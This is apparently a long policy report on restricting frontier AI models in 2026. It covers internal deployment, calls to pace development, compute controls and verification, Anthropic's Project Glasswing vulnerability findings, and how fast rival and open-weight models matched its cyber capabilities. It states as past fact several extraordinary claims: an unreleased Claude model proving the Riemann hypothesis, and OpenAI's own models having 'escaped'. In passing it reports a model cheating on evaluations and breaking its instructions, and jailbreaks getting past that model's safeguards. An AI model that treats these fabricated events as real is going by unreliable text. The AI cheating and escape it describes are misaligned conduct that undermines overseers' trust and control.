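Axios' account does not show how common these views are, since the sources are anonymous and the two companies employ thousands of people. But Anthropic is right about the proposal's main weakness. Keeping a model internal stops outsiders from misusing it, which is valuable if the model behaves well. The staff, however, were worried about models their developers could not control. Such a model might do more damage inside the company, where it can reach source code and help train its successors, than in a customer's chat window.

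The proposal would also concentrate the strongest systems in a few companies. Anthropic and OpenAI already have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell. An unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had sought for more than 150 years. If such models were never released, their owners would have an advantage in every field where the models were useful, including AI research, which would help them build even stronger models. Outside security teams would lose the head start that programmes like Glasswing give them. Legislators would have to write rules for systems they knew only from the companies' descriptions.

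OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem. Its head of global affairs wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules", and that public standards and independent verification should reduce the concentration of power. Outside evaluators with access to internal models, like those in Anthropic's June framework, would reduce secrecy, but they would not let anyone else use the model.

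### The Pacing the Frontier statement

If a model is dangerous wherever the company keeps it, the remaining option is to delay building it. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a statement called Pacing the Frontier. Of these, 867 gave their names and 267 signed anonymously, according to a copy of the list of signatories (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The total passed 1,200 the next day. Dario Amodei signed, along with two other Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

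The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories said society might need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight.

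The lab employees' open letter does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. A 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute had gone much further, demanding a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, praised the employees' narrower wording, which separates preparing for a slowdown from starting one. That wording probably brought in more signatures, but it also makes a signature weak evidence of when, if ever, the signer would want to slow down.

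The signatories thought competition prevented any company from slowing down alone, a situation Axios compared to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other does, each company gains more by racing, so both race and gain 1 instead of 3.

The dilemma changes if a company believes that racing alone could end in a disaster that hits it too. Suppose this lowers the lone racer's gain from 4 to 2. Each company then does best by slowing down as long as the other also slows, and each mainly needs proof that the other is doing so. Much of the dispute over pacing therefore depends on how dangerous the companies really think the next models are, and on whether they can check each other.

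### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

Pachocki hoped that developers would agree to slow down voluntarily. In September he wrote that the rapid rise of machine intelligence called for "extreme caution", and OpenAI promised to slow or stop work on any system it could not sufficiently safeguard. At a staff meeting that month, Sam Altman discussed pausing voluntarily alongside rival laboratories. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that agreement might be difficult. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for a joint pause, cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts thought laboratories should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

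On 22 November Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a limit that no model could cross until they had reached a concrete safety milestone, such as a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning. They would then set the next limit. This would fill a gap in the September accord, which never requires a company to stop.

Pachocki suggested basing the limit partly on log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average of −log *p* over a text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower score means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities between about 0.68 and 0.7, but did not know what they would be. Such a limit could therefore apply before anyone had invented a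 test for the dangerous ability.

Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that companies' scores are not comparable, because Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. If two equally good models both have a total score of 1.4 on a word, one that divides the word into two tokens averages 0.7, while one that divides it into four averages 0.35 and appears much closer to the limit. Dividing the total score by the number of characters instead would correct this, provided the companies used the same text and no model had seen it in training. Pachocki had also allowed for other measurements.

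Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea a week later. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they wanted laboratories to agree on how far superintelligence could go, with safeguards in place before each step up.

### Why restraint might have to begin before training

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments should prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models, because they may be unable to contain one once it exists. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, substantially help build one that could, or be modified to do either.

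Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, which are hard to hide, but running the finished model takes only a few. The parameters of the largest open-weight models fit into about one terabyte, roughly the capacity of a portable hard drive, and ordinary training leaves many copies on many machines. A developer could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival country. If Barnett is right, governments would have to permanently watch everyone who might have a copy of a dangerous model, even if its developer never released it.

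Barnett's plan would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computation. Governments would move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and check one another's compliance. People could keep using existing models that were not catastrophically dangerous.

The plan would also have to restrict the research that drives the falling costs Toner described. Estimates of how much the computation needed for a given ability falls each year range from threefold to sixtyfold. A model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years at the low end of that range, and about 28 at the high end, which inspectors would have little chance of finding.

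Barnett admits that nobody can say in advance what a model will be able to do, so a limit on training would also block some harmless models. Barnett would accept this if governments decided a halt was necessary, but for now asks only for preparations: tracking chips, developing ways to monitor them, and making companies report what their models can do. These measures would be useful even to a government that never stopped anyone from training a model.

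It may already be late for this approach. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which is on sale, reached the High threshold for helping to build better models. It is unclear whether it helps enough to meet Barnett's definition, and there is no agreed test for this.

### China, sincerity and verification

Trump's argument about competition with China applies to slowing down as well as to binding rules. The signatories of Pacing the Frontier agree that no country can slow down alone, so they asked for an international effort. Barnett adds that the United States and China dominate both AI development and world politics, so an agreement between them could bring in most of their allies. This answers the objection that slowing down means unilateral surrender, but it doesn't show that China would agree. An agreement would also have to cover open-weight releases, because one dangerous model on the internet could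 defeat it. Google and OpenAI signed the letter supporting open weights only days before their employees asked for ways to slow down.

The companies also have a financial reason to keep developing AI. Axios estimates that about 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI. Barnett expects restraint to become more expensive as the economy relies more on AI, and expects the companies to lobby against it. These pressures are a reason to prepare early, but they may also keep governments from doing so.

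Sceptics doubt that executives who call for a slowdown mean it. OpenAI was short of computing capacity when Altman raised a joint pause in September, and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Several employees told Mills that they feared executives would put profit before safety. However, OpenAI has paused training twice, spent computing power on monitoring and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. It gave something up by doing so, but the pauses lasted about two weeks or less, and it took these steps after its own models had escaped. They are better evidence that OpenAI will stop to repair a known fault than that it would give up a lead over its rivals. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI laws asked for a stronger sign of commitment, calling on all frontier laboratories to set up an agreed pacing framework immediately.

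Even sincere promises may fail if nobody can check them. Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Inspectors can't count copies of a model the way they count missiles, so Barnett proposes that they count chips, which only a few factories make. Satellite images, power use and sales records could reveal large data centres without a visit.

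Inspectors would then have to distinguish forbidden training from permitted use. The devices for this are still at an early stage and would have to withstand tampering by governments. Governments may also refuse to let inspectors into military data centres or secret research programmes. Barnett's last resort is to switch off the chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the power is off. That would be much easier to verify, but every country that agreed to it could no longer use those chips to run the AI models it already had.

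## What early access did for software defenders

The argument for restricted release assumes that defenders who get a model first will remove flaws that attackers would otherwise have exploited. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the best test of this assumption so far. Its partners clearly found many more flaws than before, but it is harder to tell how many they fixed and whether the fixes hindered attackers.

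### How many flaws defenders found

By 22 May, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic and roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic wrote that most partners had each found hundreds in their own software within a month, and that several were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. In October it reported at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic based this figure on a survey of only some partners and expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. Outsiders cannot check either total because most of the flaws are still secret, partly to protect users who do not yet have a fix.

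Mozilla announced that version 150 of its Firefox browser contained fixes for 271 flaws found with an early version of Mythos Preview (quoted in Schneier, *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, 2026). A previous search with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in TechRepublic, *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, 2026). The two searches were not a controlled comparison, and Mozilla may have put more effort into the second, but a twelvefold difference is hard to explain by effort alone.

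*Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026), a count of public records by the research group Epoch AI, found that notable organisations published about 1,500 high- and critical-severity flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. The count confirms an increase without relying on Anthropic's figures, but it cannot separate the effect of Mythos from that of other AI tools. OpenAI was running a similar programme for defenders at the time.

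### Comparing firms with and without access

Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London tried to isolate the effect of access in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, published in November. Mosk collected all 176,384 flaws added to the industry's shared public catalogue between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 listed only in China's national database. For each flaw, Mosk worked out whose product it affected, who found it (where recorded), and whether attackers were known to have exploited it.

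The firms with access were the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. Mosk mainly compared them with 267 Chinese firms, because Anthropic's terms barred Chinese companies from all its models throughout the period. The comparison covers the six months before the April launch and the six months after it, and uses this equation:

log(1 + *N*) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

*N* is the number of flaws a firm published in a month, and access is 1 if the firm had Mythos Preview that month and 0 otherwise. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft's size, and the month effect accounts for changes that affected every firm. β measures how much more disclosures grew at the firms with access. The estimate was 0.784, and since e^0.784 is about 2.2, disclosures at these firms more than doubled relative to those at the Chinese firms. The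 firms with access had each published 29 flaws a month before the launch, so the increase is about 36 more per firm each month.

As a check, Mosk also compared the 13 firms with 26 large non-Chinese companies, including Oracle and Intel, that were not launch partners. This comparison stops in May because some of the 26 may have joined when Glasswing expanded in June. The table gives the results and the 13 firms' starting levels. The starting levels differ slightly because the two comparisons of exploitation begin on different dates.

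| Outcome for the 13 firms | Against Chinese firms | Against 26 large firms elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws published per firm and month | Up about 120%, from 29 | Up about 40% |
| High-impact flaws per firm and month | Up about 150%, from 14 | No estimate |
| Share that attackers exploited within one month | Down 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% | Down 0.6 points, from 1.6%; not statistically significant |
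| Share that attackers exploited within three months | Down 0.8 points, from 1.7%; not statistically significant | Down 1.2 points, from 1.9% |
| Share that attackers were already exploiting at publication | Down about 70%, from 1.2% | Down about 60%, from 1.4% |
| Number that attackers exploited within three months | No reliable estimate | No detectable change |

High-impact flaws, those that could do more damage than the median flaw, increased the most. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, rose about as much as flaws that a crash reveals. The firms don't seem to have been clearing out old reports. Flaws in a backlog would have waited a long time, but the median time between reserving a catalogue number for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22. Flaws credited to the firms' own security teams rose from about 4 a month per firm to 32.

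Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison. Two companies known mainly for routers, Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for over 40% of the Chinese flaws in the period, and Chinese law restricts what companies and researchers may publish. If China had tightened those rules in April, the 13 firms would have appeared to pull ahead for reasons unrelated to Mythos. Mosk found no sign of this, since Chinese companies published more of their own flaws after the launch than before. A test that set Glasswing's start date a year too early showed no effect, so the method does not always produce a jump. Adding Russian firms to the comparison did not change the result, but they contributed only ten flaws.

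The comparison with large firms elsewhere gives a much smaller increase, and there are reasons to think it is too small. It covers only the first two months, before most of the growth. Some of the comparison firms may also have had the model, since Anthropic gave it to more than 40 unnamed organisations at the launch. At least one, Cloudflare, did. Mosk lists it among the firms without access, but Anthropic's May update gave it as an example of a partner and reported that it had found 2,000 bugs in its critical systems. Cloudflare published no flaws in the catalogue in April and May. A company that repairs its own servers often has nothing for customers to install and so has little reason to publish flaws, so public records miss part of what defenders gained.

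However, the 26 firms could use publicly available American models and the Chinese firms could not, so the larger estimate for Mythos may include some of those models' effect. Mosk tested this by allowing for a separate jump in February, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The increase linked to Mythos Preview then fell from 120% to about 63%, with a further 57% dating from February. Partners already had Mythos Preview in March, so it may have caused some of the earlier jump too. The estimate also does not separate out the effect of OpenAI's restricted cyber models, which many of the same companies received from May. The doubling is most safely read as the effect of having the best American models, with Mythos Preview probably responsible for a large part of it.

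### Whether attackers lost anything

If defenders were removing flaws that attackers would have used, attackers should have had less success against the 13 firms. The falling shares in the table seem to support this, especially the share for zero-days. Zero-days here are flaws that attackers were already exploiting at publication. Mosk cites research showing that such a flaw stays unpatched for a median of nine days even after someone detects the attack.

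But the number of exploited flaws did not detectably change. Both before and after the launch, the 13 firms together published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. At 29 flaws per firm, they originally published 377 a month, so 6.5 was 1.7% of the total. If the total rises by two thirds to 628 and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share falls by two fifths to 1.0%.

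Mosk accepts this explanation, attributing the lower share to "dilution" and calling the decline "suggestive rather than established". The regressions control for each flaw's type and severity, but not for how it was found. A company often learns about a zero-day by detecting an attack, while a flaw found by scanning is by definition not found that way. Adding thousands of flaws found by scanning therefore lowers the share almost automatically.

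Showing that Glasswing had prevented attacks would also require a fall in the number of zero-days. Mosk expects any fall to come later, because the zero-days that attackers used between April and September were largely developed before the launch. The 13 firms also have only about four zero-days a month between them, which is too few to reveal even a large drop in half a year.

The finding of "no change" is compatible with a wide range of effects. In the comparison with large firms elsewhere, the best estimate is that attackers exploited about a third fewer flaws within three months, but the plausible range runs from about two thirds fewer to nearly 40% more. The comparison with Chinese firms is weak because it includes only eight Chinese flaws that attackers exploited within three months, against 59 at the 13 firms. The Chinese count is low partly because evidence of attacks on Chinese products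 takes a median of 175 days to appear.

The result is more useful for judging whether publishing so many flaws gave attackers new targets. Attackers did get more material. Relative to the large firms elsewhere, the number of the 13 firms' flaws with public attack code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. The new flaws also rated as high as the old ones on a standard score for forecasting exploitation, although early scores depend heavily on how dangerous a flaw looks. These figures gave reason to expect attacks to rise along with disclosures, but Mosk found no evidence that they did.

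*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from the security firm VulnCheck, traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. Its author, Patrick Garrity, took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. However, attackers exploit only about 1% of all published flaws within three months, so a low number was likely in any case. A successful head start would also produce a low number, if makers fixed the flaws before attackers knew about them.

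### Outside researchers moved to other code

Large software companies also pay outside researchers to report flaws. These researchers did not have Mythos Preview, but from April they were competing with security teams that did. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers and teams who had received credit for at least one flaw in 2024. Those who had worked only on the 13 firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch than researchers who had never worked on it. The first group reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other non-Chinese companies' code, and was no more likely to stop reporting altogether.

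This suggests that early access also helped some companies that did not receive it, because skilled people turned to their software instead. The change per person is small, at about one fewer flaw in the 13 firms' code every two years for researchers who specialised in that code. Part of the change may continue a shift that was already under way in 2025.

Overall, reports from outsiders tripled across the 13 firms, mainly because of people who had received no credit in 2024. Reports from individual researchers rose from about 11 a month per firm to 33. These researchers had no access to Mythos Preview, so something else must also have increased the number of flaws found, most likely the AI models that anyone could use. This is another reason not to attribute the whole rise in disclosures to early access.

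### Early access compared with public release

Mosk compares firms that had Mythos Preview with firms that did not, at a time when attackers did not have it either. Nobody has observed what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April. The 13 firms would presumably still have found many more flaws, and so would thousands of companies outside Glasswing, but attackers would have been searching the same code with the same model.

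The rise in disclosures is therefore good evidence that a better model helps the defenders who have it, and critics of restriction also believe that it does. The case for giving it to defenders first depends on how much harm attackers would have done with it during those months, and the study has no data on that. Landolt and colleagues tried to estimate this harm, but they used success rates that a language model supplied.

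Defenders can fix many flaws without a restricted model. In May Anthropic released Claude Security to its business customers. The product scans a company's code and suggests fixes. Anthropic says customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Public models miss the most sophisticated flaws and are worse than restricted ones at exploiting the flaws they find. But a company that has never scanned its code may have plenty of simpler flaws to fix first, and a public model can reach many more such companies than Glasswing did.

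### Fixing and installing

For flaws that reached the public record, Mosk found no sign that the larger number made software companies slower to fix them. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes outside researchers' findings to software companies, records when it reported each flaw and when the company shipped a fix. The firms with access fixed these flaws about as quickly as before, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Even before the launch, they fixed only 28% of such flaws within 90 days. Distributors of the Linux operating system, whose security teams did not have the model, still passed on fixes for the 13 firms' flaws in a median of one day.

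These measures exclude flaws that have not yet been fixed. The study's estimates imply about 470 extra published flaws a month across the 13 firms, while Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 serious ones in roughly the first month. The second figure covers more organisations and includes internal systems whose flaws may never become public, so the gap is not just a backlog of unfixed flaws. Even so, Mosk thinks the makers' capacity to fix flaws may be the real limit.

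The clearest evidence of a bottleneck comes from open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scans this software itself and publishes a dashboard tracking the progress of its findings (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded some of the first figures.

| Open-source findings | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
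| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Human review slows reporting because security firms working with Anthropic check whether each finding is real before reporting it. By November they had reviewed only 6,376 findings. Maintainers also take time to patch the flaws. Anthropic wrote in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up. Schneier objected at the time, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that software makers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures without the details.

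By November VulnCheck thought the position was getting worse, because Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings listed only 217 fixed flaws, 15 more than in early September. But the ledger appears to lag behind the dashboard. VulnCheck itself had noted in September that the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws when the ledger showed 202. According to the dashboard, maintainers fixed another 208 flaws in those two months, so the claim that fixing had stalled depends on the less complete count. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German review of the dispute, adds that neither source includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own software.

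VulnCheck's complaint about the burden on maintainers is stronger. To get around the shortage of reviewers, Anthropic now sends many findings directly to maintainers without an outside check. It sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports this way. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Daniel Stenberg, the maintainer of the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports and had assessed 25. He rejected 19 as not being security flaws and rated the other six as low severity. Anthropic's dashboard gives a success rate of 94.2%, but this covers only findings that the security firms reviewed. Curl is one unusually well-examined project, so its results may be worse than average. They still show how a model that finds flaws easily can leave volunteers with the harder work of checking the reports.

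Delay also shortens defenders' head start. VulnCheck found 18 flaws that someone had fixed before Anthropic reported them, and more than 1,600 ledger entries marked as duplicates. Some duplicates may be repeated findings by Anthropic's own models. But where other researchers found a flaw independently, an attacker could also have found it during the wait for review.

There is even less evidence about whether users installed the fixes. Mosk does not observe this, and Anthropic warns that a flaw it counts as patched may still be open on many machines. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that, according to Moody's, flaws that attackers are already exploiting typically take three months to patch. At that pace, a flaw that a software maker fixed in May could still be open in a hospital in August, giving attackers three months to study the fix.

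## How long a restriction holds

A hospital that takes until August to install a fix released in May is in more danger if attackers get a model like Claude Mythos Preview in June than if they get one in November. Attackers could get one if a rival released an equivalent model, somebody published one with open weights, the developer widened access, or they gained unauthorized access to the restricted model.

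By early November OpenAI had nearly matched Mythos Preview, Anthropic had put a model of the same class on sale, and a Chinese company had published the weights of another. These events helped attackers to different degrees, because OpenAI and Anthropic could still police their models after release and the Chinese company could not.

### What Anthropic was restricting

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In one set, a model must break into a small target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, but Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time.

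AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system.

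The ranges were easier to attack than a well-run company's network. They had no active defenders, defensive software or penalty for setting off alarms, and the model started with network access. AISI therefore could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. But the model improved while Anthropic was restricting access to it. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

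CAISI, the US government's testing centre, compared Mythos Preview with other models on ExploitBench, the test that OpenAI later used for GPT-6 Astra. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it from 41 recent flaws in Chrome's V8 software. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the percentage of milestones the model reaches, from crashing the program to taking control of it. The table gives the results from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), along with scores on a second test made up of hacking puzzles.

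| Model | ExploitBench | Hacking puzzles | Who could use it in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 | Approved organisations |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 | The public, with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 | The public, with safeguards |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 | Anyone who downloaded it |

GPT-5.5's lead on the puzzles could be due to chance, but Mythos Preview's lead on ExploitBench is too large for that. CAISI measured the American models without the separate safeguards on their public versions, so an ordinary customer could not have got this much help from GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 never refused in a trial of ten ExploitBench tasks.

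### The first rival

AISI published its results for GPT-5.5 on 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of expert-level tasks in AISI's advanced suite, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' promised head start was disappearing faster than expected.

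GPT-5.5 was further behind Mythos Preview at turning a known flaw into a working attack. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* cites an academic test of 898 real flaws in which GPT-5.5 produced 120 working exploits and Mythos Preview produced 157. GPT-5.5 scored about three quarters as high as Mythos Preview on both this test and ExploitBench.

AISI suggested that hacking skill may emerge as a by-product of general improvements in reasoning, coding and working independently. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically to find flaws, and OpenAI had not copied it. If AISI is right, a developer that restricts its own model can do little to delay rivals, who will acquire the skill while trying to build better programming assistants.

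By mid-August, four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. These releases ended Anthropic's lead over other developers, but attackers gained less from them because the public versions had safeguards and OpenAI offered its more permissive versions only to vetted defenders.

### Anthropic's own release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, 63 days after announcing Glasswing. Some partners had been using a model of this class since before the announcement, so their exclusive access lasted about three months.

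How much this release helped attackers depends on how well Fable 5's safeguards work. A criminal who found a reliable way around the classifiers would have something close to the restricted Mythos 5, at least until Anthropic noticed and blocked the bypass or took the model offline.

### How far open-weight models trail

Evaluators estimate how far an open-weight model is behind by finding an earlier closed model that performed equally well and counting the months between the two releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, found that two Chinese models trailed American ones by four to seven months. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a model released four months earlier on the short exercises and one released almost seven months earlier on the ranges. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the exercises but did worse on The Last Ones. The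 gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

Four to seven months from the announcement of Mythos Preview is early August to early November 2026. Anthropic was more optimistic in June, when it forecast 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

AISI's estimate was not a forecast for Mythos Preview. The closed models it used for comparison were all released before April, and AISI warned that open-weight developers might not repeat the unusually large jump seen with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

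Later in July AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench. The most serious result in that test is being able to run any program on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. But Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Moonshot was about to publish a model that could sometimes complete that attack, less than four months after a model first did so.

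### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. On 29 September Anthropic researchers said that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete attacks by itself. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in this finding because it competes with Z.ai and had warned of this development. CAISI had assessed GLM-5.3 earlier in September and rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

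Epoch AI's estimate suggests that GLM-5.3 had not quite caught up with Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates that GLM-5.3 scored about as well on Epoch's cybersecurity index as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that is January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Both assessments may be right, because a model can be behind on an overall index and still be about as good at one dangerous task.

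GLM-5.3 was in any case capable enough to carry out some attacks. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave it fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. Using about $1,000 of computing, it worked out the flaws from the fixes and built attacks on six recent versions of the browser. An attacker who starts from a fix already knows where the flaw is, so this takes less skill than what Mythos Preview did.

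Some of GLM-5.3's abilities are harder to judge from a score, because a model that cheats can score well without having the skill an attacker would need. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on tests by the security firm Irregular, in which the model succeeded at some multistage attacks but broke its instructions in separate evaluations.

The clearest match was Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot launched it in late October and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to publish the weights by 4 November. AISI's December evaluation, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found the two models about equal on three new ranges, which had stronger defences than the earlier ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach this level. Neither model finished AISI's hardest range.

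*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the model. This is one of the few precautions available to a developer that intends to release the weights to everyone. AISI's result suggests that the reduction left the model's ability to carry out long network attacks largely intact. Kimi K3.1 Pro may still be well behind Mythos Preview at attacking software like V8, unless somebody retrains it to restore its exploit-writing ability.

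| Event in 2026 | Time since 7 April | Compared with Mythos Preview | Main obstacle for attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's results for GPT-5.5, 30 April | 23 days | About equal on exercises, weaker at building exploits | OpenAI's safeguards and account checks |
| Claude Fable 5, 9 June | 63 days | Same class | Anthropic's safeguards |
| Kimi K3, weights due by 27 July | Under 4 months | Well behind | Limited ability |
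| GLM-5.3, August | 4 to 5 months | Similar according to Anthropic, somewhat behind on Epoch's index | Cost of running it |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights in November | About 7 months | Equal to the newer Mythos 5 on simulated networks | Cost of running it |

Restricting Mythos Preview therefore gave defenders a lead of roughly four to seven months over attackers who relied on open-weight models. The lead was four months if GLM-5.3 counts as a match, and seven if only Kimi K3.1 Pro does. Either way, the capability spread to one or two companies sooner than Anthropic had predicted in June. But its forecast was about "many other AI companies", and the evaluations do not yet show that many have caught up.

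The lead of four to seven months was about 17 to 30 weeks, compared with the 12 to 24 weeks recommended in Landolt and colleagues' game. By that rough standard, it was long enough to be useful.

### What a steady lag means

AISI thinks the gap between open and closed models has stayed roughly the same since July. If that continues, defenders can keep a lead by moving to newer models, even once the restriction on an older one no longer serves a purpose. Members of Anthropic's programme, for example, had Mythos 5.1 by October.

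AISI measures progress by estimating how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. Between late 2024 and February 2026, that time doubled every 4.7 months. At this rate, a model that is *m* months ahead can handle tasks 2^(*m*/4.7) times as long, or about 1.8 times for a four-month lead and 2.8 times for a seven-month lead. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the trend, so the difference may now be larger.

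A lead of this size would help security teams that always have the newest model. It is less useful to a utility that has no access to that model, or that needs more time than the lead provides to install a fix. Although the lead has not changed much, the capabilities that others gain when it ends are much greater than they were a year ago.

### The tools around the model

These comparisons score models, but people always run a model with other software that lets it use tools and keep track of a long task. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) argues that the danger depends on the whole system. A government that restricts one model controls only part of that system, and attackers can replace the model with another.

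To separate the two contributions, they wrote a program of about 550 lines with nine deliberate flaws and searched it with a model small enough to run on a laptop. The model has 1.2 billion parameters, fewer than GPT-2 had in 2019. The full system, which combined several copies of the model with a pattern-matching program, hand-written test inputs and a tool that detects memory errors, found all nine flaws. Without the hand-made parts, the model identified two of the flawed lines and never triggered a flaw by running the program.

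Riegler and colleagues do not treat the perfect score as a measure of what their system could do elsewhere, because they had adjusted the system against the same nine flaws. The model also contributed almost nothing to that score, because another part of the system had already found the one flaw credited to the model. The experiment is good evidence that a test can credit a model with work done by its tools, but it does not show that good tools can turn a weak model into something like Mythos Preview.

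Their case is stronger where they cite AgentFlow, another group's project. The same model completed between 20% and 80% of 89 computing tasks, depending on the software around it. AgentFlow's automatic search for better software then helped an open-weight model find ten previously unknown flaws in a web browser. That search used 192 specialised chips for a week, which a state or a wealthy criminal group could afford but most novices could not.

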